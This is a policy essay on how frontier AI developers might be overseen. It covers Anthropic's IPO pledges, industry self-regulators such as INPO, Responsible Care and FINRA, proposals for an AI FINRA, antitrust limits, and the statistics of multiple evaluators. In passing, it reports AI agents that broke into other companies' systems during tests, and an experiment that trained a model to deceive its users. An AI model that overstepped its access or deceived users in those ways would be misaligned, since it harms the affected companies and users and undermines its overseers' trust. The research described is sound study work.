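On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That sounds close to the old pledge, but Zvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. The two positions may be compatible if Anthropic would delay one unsafe model but not its research in general. An investor who relied on a knowingly false statement could sue, but a later change of mind would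 not make Amodei's statement false when he made it.

### Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is an example of a product-testing organisation that moved towards the stock market. William Merrill founded it in Chicago in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who had to pay for fires caused by faulty wiring. It became the best-known product tester in the United States, and its mark appears on lamps, chargers and fire doors. For most of its history, UL was a non-profit that charged manufacturers for tests.

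In 2012 UL moved its testing business into a for-profit subsidiary, now called UL Solutions. The subsidiary's non-profit parent, UL Standards & Engagement, writes safety standards. In April 2024 the parent sold roughly $1 billion of its shares in the subsidiary on the New York Stock Exchange. It kept about four-fifths of the company, with ten votes for each of its shares, so public investors could not outvote it.

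The sale mainly gave the non-profit parent money for its own activities, and gave UL Solutions shares that it could use to pay staff or buy other companies. UL Solutions received none of the money, so the usual argument for conversion, that the work needs capital, does not explain this listing very well.

There seems to be no published comparison of UL's tests before and after either change, so nobody can say with confidence whether they became better or worse. Recalls of certified products would be a poor measure of test quality, because the products also changed. Shareholders might press for faster work, as former Moody's employees said happened after that company went public. But manufacturers already paid UL when it was a non-profit, so it was under pressure to please them then too.

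UL also has protections that AI evaluators lack. It has more than 80,000 customers, so it can lose one without much harm. The federal workplace safety agency decides which laboratories may certify equipment for American workplaces, requires them to be independent of manufacturers, and can withdraw its recognition. An AI evaluator with three possible clients and no public supervisor would take a much bigger risk than UL by seeking investors.

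### The case for conversion

OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. It probably could not have competed on donations. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company in 2025 was worth about a thousand times what donors had given in the early years. Even if the Foundation has less control than the original board, it has far more money to spend on safety research and other public purposes.

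Anthropic makes the related argument that safety researchers need access to strong models, because a method that works on a weak model might fail on a stronger one. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained a model to deceive its users and then tested whether standard safety training would remove the deception. A company that builds strong models can also influence its competitors. When Anthropic offered outside evaluators much deeper access in September 2026, OpenAI promised to match it. A small charity with no advanced model could not have put OpenAI under the same pressure.

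These are good reasons for a safety-minded developer to raise money, but weaker reasons to give investors power over safety decisions. Amazon and Google bought huge stakes in Anthropic without general voting rights, so some investors will evidently pay for a share of the profits alone. A developer can also use the argument to justify doing almost anything its rivals do. Zvi notes that Anthropic's prospectus presents using AI to speed up AI research as necessary to its business, though Anthropic has itself warned about the dangers.

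The argument applies even less to evaluators, which need access to models, skilled staff and some computing power but do not have to build a frontier model. METR's $71 million in commitments would pay for about nine hours of what Anthropic has to spend on computing and other purchases in the coming year.

### Which legal devices have held

Charity law has protected charities' money better than their control of companies. When the health insurer Blue Cross of California became a for-profit company in the 1990s, the state made it endow two foundations with about $3 billion. This preserved the insurer's value for the public, but a charity no longer ran the company. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have had a similar result, and the non-profit kept its power over the company's board only after two attorneys general became involved. Their supervision has so far done more to preserve the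 non-profit's control than the donor's lawsuit or the 2023 board's right to dismiss the chief executive.

Public benefit status on its own is easy to give up. Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped the status by May 2024, soon after he first sued OpenAI over its mission. Delaware used to require a two-thirds shareholder vote to drop the status, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the company's charter sets a different threshold.

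Special voting rights can last much longer. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Danish brewer since the 1880s, and now has about three-quarters of the votes with roughly 30% of the shares. In 2007 it lowered the minimum stake it had to own so that Carlsberg could issue shares to pay for a takeover, but it kept its majority of the votes. Anthropic's trust has similar special voting rights, but they give it less control over the board, and it has not yet publicly used them against the founders.

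The conditions on OpenAI could be stronger than any of these, because a public official can enforce them and they require directors to disregard profit on safety questions. They would be stronger still if most of the Foundation's directors had no seat at the company, and if its safety committee had its own staff and budget. But the committee will receive unredacted findings from Transluce, which gives it one source of information that OpenAI's managers do not control.

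## How a body run by its member companies polices them

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust can each restrain only one company. If that company slows down, a less careful competitor can take its customers, and Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pledge to pause. A body that every developer belonged to could hold them all to the same rules, but the companies would then be running the body that inspects them.

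Some of these bodies are consortiums, which several organisations form and govern for a shared task. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) goes further by writing and enforcing rules for its member firms, usually under a public supervisor. How strict either can be depends on its design. If members are free to leave, the body cannot adopt a rule that would make an important member quit. If a few large members pay most of the budget, they can threaten to stop paying. The people who vote on the rules may work for the companies that have to follow them, and members may even inspect themselves. The body also needs penalties large enough to matter to members, and someone outside it who can step in when it fails to act.

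### Why competitors might police each other

Suppose ten developers sell similar models. Each can save $50 million by skipping some containment checks, but doing so adds a 1% chance of an accident that would alarm customers and legislators enough to make all ten lose $2 billion each. A developer that skips the checks has an expected loss of $20 million, so it comes out $30 million ahead, while its nine competitors together lose an expected $180 million. If all ten skip the checks, each saves $50 million but faces an expected loss of $200 million. They would all be better off under a rule that made everyone do the checks.

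Developers can all benefit from a shared rule, but each would do better still by breaking it while the others kept it. Members therefore have a reason to vote for a strict rule and then resist inspection, so a body that writes rules without checking whether members follow them will probably achieve little.

The example also assumes that an accident hurts every developer. If customers move to the careless developer's competitors, those competitors gain from the accident and have less reason to pay for inspectors. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion four months after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), although its own models had broken into three companies. Damage to the industry's shared reputation does not seem to have cost it much money yet.

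### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other American utilities realised that one operator's mistakes could turn the public against all of them. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States now belongs to it.

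About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities spends a couple of weeks at each plant. They watch the operators, examine maintenance work, interview employees and grade the plant from 1, the best, to 5. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes how the institute puts pressure on weak plants. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at a yearly meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses it endangers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

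Peer pressure was not enough at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the utility a scathing letter about its managers, and the utility's two top executives soon left. In Rees's account, INPO's influence depended heavily on the NRC.

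American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% in 2002, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and every operator joined INPO, leaving researchers no non-members to compare with. INPO's reviews did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse, whose owner was a member throughout.

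An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times by a member of INPO's advisory board, *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), credits the institute with keeping its work of helping plants learn about risks separate from the regulator's binding rules and penalties. The separation is useful because an engineer may admit a mistake more readily to a visiting colleague than to an official who can fine the plant.

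This candour depends on secrecy from outsiders. When a campaign group asked the NRC for reports that INPO had voluntarily given it, the NRC refused, and in 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal. People who live near a reactor cannot look up its INPO grade. A similar body for AI could learn a great deal about developers' failures without giving customers or voters any way to act on them.

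AI developers would also find the peer inspections hard to copy. In the 1980s utilities usually sold electricity in separate territories, so an engineer from an Ohio utility could study a Pennsylvania plant without helping a competitor. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see what Anthropic most wants to hide from OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times article accepts that few developers would lend key employees or expose their intellectual property. It proposes instead hiring permanent reviewers from the many engineers who worry about AI safety, and paying them enough to keep them interested.

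The author is less confident about the threat of regulation. Industries police themselves partly because they fear the government will impose something harsher, and he thinks the American government may have lost the ability to intervene credibly. If so, an AI version of INPO would be in the position INPO was in at Peach Bottom before the NRC acted.

The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill recommended an institute like INPO for offshore drilling, and warned that the American Petroleum Institute would be a poor home for it because it lobbies for the industry. The industry set up its new Center for Offshore Safety there anyway.

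### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned about half of the business that ran the plant, and other chemical companies feared for their own reputations. In the late 1980s their American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. But they assessed their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

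Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data on the toxic emissions that about 3,600 plants reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996, adjusted for each plant's size and industry. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. Members then improved more slowly than non-members.

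King and Lenox suggested that membership improved a company's reputation whether or not the company did what the programme required, and so appealed to companies that needed a better reputation. Their comparison does not show that the programme made any company pollute more, because the companies that joined might have improved slowly without it.

In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for which companies chose to join by comparing members' plants with statistically similar ones. They estimated that membership raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. But in a companion study they found that it reduced accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. Both results depend on how well their statistical method corrected for companies' choice to join.

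If both are right, members worked harder to prevent the failures that embarrassed everyone. An explosion makes the news and hurts the whole industry, while slightly higher emissions attract little attention. AI developers might similarly put real effort into preventing another break-in and much less into tests for biological weapons, where the public would not notice careless testing until someone used a weapon.

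### FINRA, the brokers' regulator

Most proposals for an AI self-regulator copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Under federal law, almost any firm that trades securities for the public must join. FINRA writes rules, examines its members, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of FINRA's rules. Members can appeal penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court.

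FINRA can do detailed work that a government agency might not have the staff for. In November 2026 it fined one brokerage $4.2 million. According to A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million* (2026), FINRA found that the firm had approved more than 120,000 accounts without a reasonable basis for believing it knew who the customers were. Over 50 customers had sent a photograph of a landscape instead of an identity document. The firm accepted the fine without admitting or denying the findings. Some of the failures began in January 2020, nearly seven years before the penalty. An AI developer would have replaced its models many times in that period.

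FINRA grew out of a weaker body, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, experience exposed gaps in how NASD and the stock exchanges policed their members. Congress responded in 1975 by giving the SEC more power to change the rules of self-regulatory bodies and to enforce the law directly.

Even then NASD failed badly. Prices on Nasdaq, the share market NASD ran, moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC investigated and reported in 1996 that dealers had too much influence over NASD, which had not properly enforced its rules against them. NASD agreed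 to give outsiders at least half the seats on its board and to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years.

This case fits Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture about as well as Boeing's does. It took two academics with public price data to expose it, and a supervisor with legal power to correct it. AI researchers outside the companies have no comparable data, because developers keep most test results and incident logs private.

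Critics think FINRA is still too lenient. The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System* reports that FINRA filed 127 fewer formal disciplinary actions in 2025 than in the year before, while actions against small firms rose by 27%. It also cites research that found about 30% of the brokers FINRA had sanctioned still active in the industry within two years. The overall fall in cases could reflect better behaviour or weaker policing. A similar focus on small firms would be more worrying in AI, where a start-up might face inspectors from a body that its largest competitors helped to run.

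Some of FINRA's members complain that it is too strict. A bill in Congress would move its powers to the SEC. In The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*, one technology executive said advisers and brokers would prefer this because the SEC has fewer rules. An industry that had fully captured FINRA would have little reason to want it abolished.

### The proposals for a FINRA for AI

In April, Thomas (2026) proposed an AI version of FINRA in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Google published its own proposal in June and called the body a FARO. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. He said he wanted it working before the end of the year.

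Days later, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would report to the SEC and vet AI models with input from industry (carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan.

By early December 2026 nobody had created such a body, though Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Bessent got a seat on the Super Intelligence Force. The group's head, Jay Clayton, chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so both men know how FINRA works. Daws (2026) wrote in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton "may permit" industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation. But the article is about recommendations from Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations,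 a think tank, so this may have been Nguyen's advice and not White House policy.

The administration has put its effort into the Accord instead of a self-regulatory organisation. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the commitments that the White House announced on 3 December, and a self-regulatory organisation is not among them. A day earlier, Ramzanali and Lenhart still counted such an organisation among the ideas that people had only suggested.

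Compulsory membership would need a law. In late November, Tam noted in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that none of the bipartisan proposals for mandatory AI safety rules had passed. Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections, but it is unclear what the new Congress will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bills and plans that Kornbluh describes mostly rely on government authority. Senator Mark Kelly, for example, would have government scientists and security agencies set AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires.

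### Thomas's design

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, works out details that the other proposals mostly leave open. The organisation he proposes would cover any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Only a handful of models on the market pass that threshold. The public supervisor would set and update the threshold, because existing members would want to set it to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would get no vote.

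Technical staff would draft the rules, and a separate enforcement staff would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Every model would have to pass safety tests before its developer could deploy it, even internally. This requirement would have covered the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, if OpenAI's use of it in an evaluation counted as deployment. The organisation could order extra tests or stricter monitoring. The supervisor would usually handle large fines and orders to withdraw a model.

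Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. He would pay for them with a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. No developer could then threaten to withhold its dues. But Google is both a developer and one of the largest sellers of computing power, so it would still have a special interest in the size of the charge.

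Thomas would create the supervisor by building on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models for the Commerce Department. The supervisor would approve every rule. It could also ask the organisation to write a rule on a subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Without that threat, Thomas expects members to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop.

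#### How the board would vote

FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who have no significant business relationship with a member firm, and 10 industry governors. Thomas would give the public side a similar lead of two or three seats.

A majority on a board of 22 is 12 votes, so if all ten industry governors vote together, they need only two public governors to pass a rule. They need only one to block a rule, because the vote would then be 11 to 11 and a tied motion normally fails. Developers that want weak rules or none can therefore protect the status quo by winning over a single public governor.

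Suppose each of the 12 public governors has a 10% chance of siding with the industry on a given vote, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 72%, and the chance that at least two do is about 34%. If the industry is united, a two-seat public majority is therefore much weaker protection than it sounds.

The industry's governors may not all vote the same way. If two of the ten dissent, the other eight need four public votes to pass anything. Thomas expects such splits, because a rule that costs one developer a lot may cost its competitor little. He would also have developers elect industry governors together, instead of giving each company its own seat. Hassabis and Zuckerberg disagreed about whether to have a regulator at all. But all developers save money if the rules demand less testing, so they are most likely to vote together on the questions where the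 public most needs protection.

Adding one public governor would help. With 13 public governors and 10 from the industry, a united industry would need two public votes to block a rule, the same number it would need to pass one.

How people become public governors matters as much as how many there are. Under Thomas's plan, a candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting public governors. Five of the ten industry governors could therefore keep out anyone they thought too tough. Thomas reasonably wants public governors whom the industry respects, but their appointment should not require the industry's approval. The supervisor could consult developers about a candidate's competence and then let the public governors decide.

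### Objections and replies

*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could help govern AI but objects to making it the whole system. Steele, a former Treasury official, warns against locking in arrangements that benefit a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

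FINRA supports his argument, because most of its strength comes from federal law and the SEC. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sees "little evidence" that FINRA adequately polices brokers even with the SEC's backing (quoted in Ramzanali and Lenhart). An AI body without a government agency's backing would presumably do worse.

Thomas's plan partly answers this objection, since it includes a supervisor that can overrule the organisation and punish it for neglecting enforcement. The White House Accord has no such supervisor, so Steele's criticism applies more strongly to the Accord, which already exists, than to Thomas's proposal.

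Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, is more hostile to self-governance. In *Slippery slop*, she recalls that Meta began self-governance schemes around 2018, and says they seemed intended mostly to keep the government away. She writes that jury trials later revealed that Meta had concealed evidence that its products harmed children. She wants existing laws on dangerous products and negligence applied immediately, and wants Congress to require testing and independent supervision. Meta's schemes had no compulsory membership or public supervisor, so they resemble Responsible Care more than FINRA, and are better evidence against voluntary promises than against Thomas's design.

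Thomas responds to the charge of capture in *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a summary of his April proposal. He argues that technology companies already influence AI policy through opaque lobbying, and that an SRO would replace this with a formal, public process. The process would be easier to watch, but it would not replace lobbying. Brokerage firms have seats on FINRA's board and still lobby Congress and the SEC, and developers would surely do the same.

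Supporters also argue that an industry body can keep up with the technology. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI changes faster than federal agencies can write rules. Under the model it describes, members' fees would pay for testing, the body could update its tests faster, and the government would keep the final say. A private body can revise a test faster than an agency that has to publish a draft rule and wait for comments. But Thomas would have the supervisor approve every new rule, as courts would probably require, and waiting for approval would use up some of the time saved.

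Under the private nondelegation doctrine, courts can stop private bodies from exercising government power without government control. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favours free markets, raises a constitutional objection to a FINRA for AI. In November 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind horse racing's new self-regulator because the supervising agency could not change the self-regulator's rules. Congress gave the agency that power a few weeks later. In November 2024 another court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

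These rulings leave room for an AI self-regulator, but they limit how independent of the government it can be. Thomas values that independence because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He relies on the organisation's board to protect AI policy from sudden political changes, since only the board could remove its own members. Yet a president would still have plenty of influence without dismissing anyone, through a government supervisor that can rewrite the organisation's rules and veto new governors.

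Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, but he thinks it never would, because it does not let civil servants earn $1 million a year. Another possible model is the non-profit board that Congress created after Enron to oversee auditors. The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom can be certified accountants, and for years their salaries exceeded $500,000. Accounting firms get no votes. A similar AI body could hire expensive engineers without letting developers help run it. Developers would be less willing to cooperate with it, but including their staff on technical committees could recover some of that cooperation.

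### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers already have a joint non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum, which its member companies fund and govern. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes guidance on testing, supports safety research, and gives members a confidential way to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. In 2023 it announced a research fund of more than $10 million from companies and charitable donors.

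Thomas noted in April 2026 that the Forum included every major American developer except xAI, but had no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. The table compares it with the other bodies.

| | Must companies join? | Who pays? | Who votes? | Who inspects? | What penalties exist? | Who supervises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | No, but every US operator has | Member utilities | Mostly utility executives | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | A poor grade in front of other executives, and higher premiums | Nobody directly, but the NRC regulates the same plants |
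| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Only to belong to the trade association | Member companies | Member companies | Each company assessed itself | Expulsion, which the association did not use | Nobody |
| FINRA | Yes, by law | Brokerage firms | 12 public and 10 industry governors | FINRA staff | Fines, suspension and expulsion | The SEC |
| Thomas's proposal | Yes, above a training threshold | Sellers of computing power | A public majority of two or three | The organisation's staff | Extra tests and monitoring, with large fines left to the supervisor | An expanded federal AI centre |
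| Frontier Model Forum | No | Member companies, with donors to its research fund | Member companies | Nobody | None for unsafe models | Nobody |

The Forum most resembles Responsible Care, except that it does not claim to certify its members' conduct. It can spread good testing methods and warn Google about an attack that OpenAI has just discovered, but it cannot make either company delay a model. The Forum had existed for three years before the break-ins of 2026, yet at least two of its members still ran tests from which agents reached other companies' systems.

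The Forum could still be useful to a stronger organisation. City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, says the main obstacle to self-regulation in AI is getting companies to collaborate in an industry "wired for competition, not collaboration". The Forum's members have at least some practice in exchanging sensitive information. But a regulator built directly on the Forum would start with developers as its only members, and they would be well placed to choose the first rules.

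### Competition law and agreements on safety

Competitors that meet to discuss safety can break the law even with good motives. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1978 the Supreme Court applied it to a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price and defended the ban by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court replied that that safety argument was one for Congress, and that a private group could not justify its agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

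The antitrust risk to AI developers depends on what they agree to. If Google tells Anthropic about a new way to bypass safeguards, the risk is small because both remain free to compete. They could probably also develop a common test for biological weapons risk, as long as each decided for itself what to do with the result. But if they agreed not to train larger models for six months, they would be limiting what they offered customers, and a court could well treat that like an agreement between factories to produce less. Plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement of this kind.

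Companies have misused cooperation on safety before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on exhaust fumes to delay cleaner cars. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing and promised to stop. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. In both cases the alleged agreement removed the reward for outdoing competitors. A common AI standard could have the same effect if developers treated it as a maximum.

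According to Khan, Dario Amodei wants the government to exempt AI companies from antitrust law so that they can coordinate on slowing down. Thomas proposes that Congress exempt safety coordination within his organisation. Until it does, he thinks the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which protects participants in such agreements from antitrust claims. The Act requires the government to oversee the agreement, so the companies could not use safety as a pretext for meeting in private.

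Public supervision is the main condition American courts set for shielding an industry-run body from antitrust law. North Carolina's dental board, on which practising dentists held six of the eight seats, ordered non-dentists to stop offering cheap teeth whitening. The board said it was protecting the public. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to shield the board, because its members competed with the people they were shutting out and no state official actively supervised them. A board of AI developers that declared a cheap open-weight model unsafe would also be suspected of shutting out a competitor.

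An exemption for shared tests and incident reports would cover most of what an AI self-regulator needs, and officials could watch for misuse by attending the meetings and publishing the agreements. A joint slowdown calls for more caution because it would also protect the market shares of the companies that agreed to it. If a slowdown is necessary, the government should order it under a law that sets the conditions. A private agreement could not bind developers that refused to sign, and the companies that signed would decide for themselves when to resume competing.

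## What changes when several bodies share the oversight

Supporters of distributed oversight hope that a developer that wins over one overseer will still have to face the others. That depends on what happens when the overseers disagree. Each additional overseer makes the system stricter if a single objection can hold back a model, but gives the developer another chance to find a lenient overseer if a single approval is enough to release it.

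### How the decision rule changes the result

Suppose three evaluators independently test an unsafe model, and each has a 40% chance of missing the danger and passing it. If all three have to approve the release, the model gets through 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the developer needs only one approval, the same evaluators, no less honest or skilled, let it through 78.4% of the time, because all three would have to catch the danger to stop it.

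Evaluators can also fail a model that is safe. The table assumes that each does so 10% of the time.

| Rule for release | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A single evaluator approves | 40% | 10% |
| All three approve | 6.4% | 27.1% |
| At least two of three approve | 35.2% | 2.8% |
| At least one of three approves | 78.4% | 0.1% |

Here, the main benefit of a majority vote is that it prevents needless delays. It stops only a few more unsafe models than a single evaluator would.

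Requiring unanimous approval also delays safe models. Suppose five out of 100 models are unsafe. Moving from one evaluator to three that must all approve a release prevents about 1.7 unsafe releases and blocks about 16 more safe models, or roughly ten needless delays for each unsafe release prevented. Those delays are worth accepting if the danger is a biological weapon, especially as the developer can answer the objection and apply again, but not if the danger is bad tax advice.

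These figures also assume that the evaluators make their mistakes independently. Suppose that half the time all three pass or fail the model together, perhaps because they run the same test. Under the unanimity rule, the unsafe model then gets through 23.2% of the time, more than three times as often as before.

A software experiment suggests that shared blind spots are common. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had students at two American universities separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million inputs. Most versions were very reliable. But on more than a thousand inputs, at least two versions failed together, far more often than would happen by chance, because different programmers tended to make mistakes on the same hard cases. AI evaluators probably have more in common than those students did, since many hire from the same few developers and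 take grants from the same foundations. A second evaluator is therefore most useful if it works differently from the first, for instance by studying a model's internal workings while the first tries to misuse the model.

None of these rules governs American frontier models today, because no outside evaluator has to approve a release. Counting evaluators can also overstate the amount of oversight. OpenAI has four embedded assessors, but they study different things, so if only METR examines a training run, that run has had one outside check.

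A developer that chooses its own evaluator can come close to the one-approval rule even if the law requires a thorough assessment, because it can sound out three evaluators and hire the one that seems least worried. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that this kind of shopping can inflate bond ratings even when every agency reports its honest opinion, because the issuer publishes the most favourable one. In their model the problem grows as assets become more complicated and honest opinions differ more, and honest opinions about frontier models differ a great deal.

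It would help if AI developers had to name every evaluator they approached. In a similar arrangement in 2008, the three big rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to disclose which mortgage securities deals they had reviewed, and to charge for their preliminary reviews whether or not the bank then hired them.

### Evidence that competing checkers grow lenient

Moody's and S&P dominated the bond-rating business until Fitch expanded through a series of mergers from 1997. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn compared industries by how much market share Fitch gained in each. Where Fitch gained more, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

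Kee-Hong Bae and colleagues disputed that finding in 2015, arguing that differences between industries affect both ratings and Fitch's market share. Once they allowed for those differences, they found no relation between ratings and market share. A 2014 study by Han Xia found that S&P's ratings of companies became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, began rating the same companies. Competition may therefore push checkers to serve whoever chooses them, in which case a rival that answers to the public would be much more valuable than another that answers to developers.

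Vehicle emissions tests provide clearer evidence, because inspectors apply the same legal limits to millions of similar products. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 privately run inspection stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. The state limited what stations could charge, so they could not easily compete for drivers by lowering prices, but they could compete by making the test easier.

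An AI evaluator is probably under more pressure to pass a model than a garage is to pass a car, because a developer whose model fails may lose months of sales, while a driver whose car fails faces a repair bill. But journalists will notice if the evaluator of a famous model cheats, whereas a garage that cheats can go unnoticed among thousands of others.

#### The PIP breast implants

The regulation of medical devices in the European Union shows what can happen when checkers compete across borders. Before selling a high-risk device, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation (often a private company) that a national government has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer can choose a notified body in any member state and pays it for the assessment, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU.

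The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) held a certificate for its breast implants from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. For years PIP filled most of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants. A French court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

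The PIP case is weaker evidence about competition than people sometimes suggest, because PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, and nothing shows that it chose TÜV Rheinland for being lenient. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, although they had to act on signs that a device broke the rules. But competition helps explain why such visits were rare, since a notified body that introduced them on its own would have given its clients a reason to leave. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an invented hip implant with serious known faults and found European certifiers willing to help bring it to market.

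Having more than one overseer did not help either, because they did not act on one another's findings. The US Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and sent the company a public warning letter about how it made another type of implant. PIP kept its European certification for ten more years.

The EU has since made surprise visits compulsory and tightened the requirements for notified bodies. Too few bodies qualified in time, so in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates for devices already on sale. AI has even fewer capable evaluators, so a legislature that sets high standards for them will also need a plan to train more.

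### From regulatory markets to licensed verifiers

Most American proposals for competing AI overseers descend from *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their plan, a government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy regulation from a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and can switch. For example, a government might set a maximum rate of serious fraud by AI agents. One regulator might then inspect companies' code, while another might use AI to monitor the agents' transactions. Hadfield and Clark expect companies to compare regulators on cost and efficiency, and so to reward those that find better methods.

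Ball's proposal drew heavily on their paper but made joining voluntary, and it rewarded developers that joined with protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Each year, a licensed body would audit the developers it had certified, and a government commission would periodically audit and relicense the body. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that has turned his proposal into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers.

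Ball's proposed protection from lawsuits would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm from a model that escapes while its own developer is using it. Hugging Face could therefore still have sued OpenAI. Ball also suggests that legislators could remove or weaken the protection above a certain level of damage, such as $500 million.

His main safeguard against leniency is collective punishment. If the commission finds that a private body was negligent, it can revoke the body's licence, and every developer the body certified loses its legal protection at once. A careful developer would therefore avoid a lax body, because a disaster caused by a careless client could end the careful developer's protection too.

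The threat that a lenient body will lose its licence deters a developer from choosing it only if the developer's expected loss exceeds its savings. Suppose a lenient body saves a developer $30 million a year but has an extra 2% chance each year of losing its licence. The developer still gains by choosing that body unless losing protection would cost the developer more than $1.5 billion. The loss would probably be much smaller if the developer could get a new certificate elsewhere within weeks.

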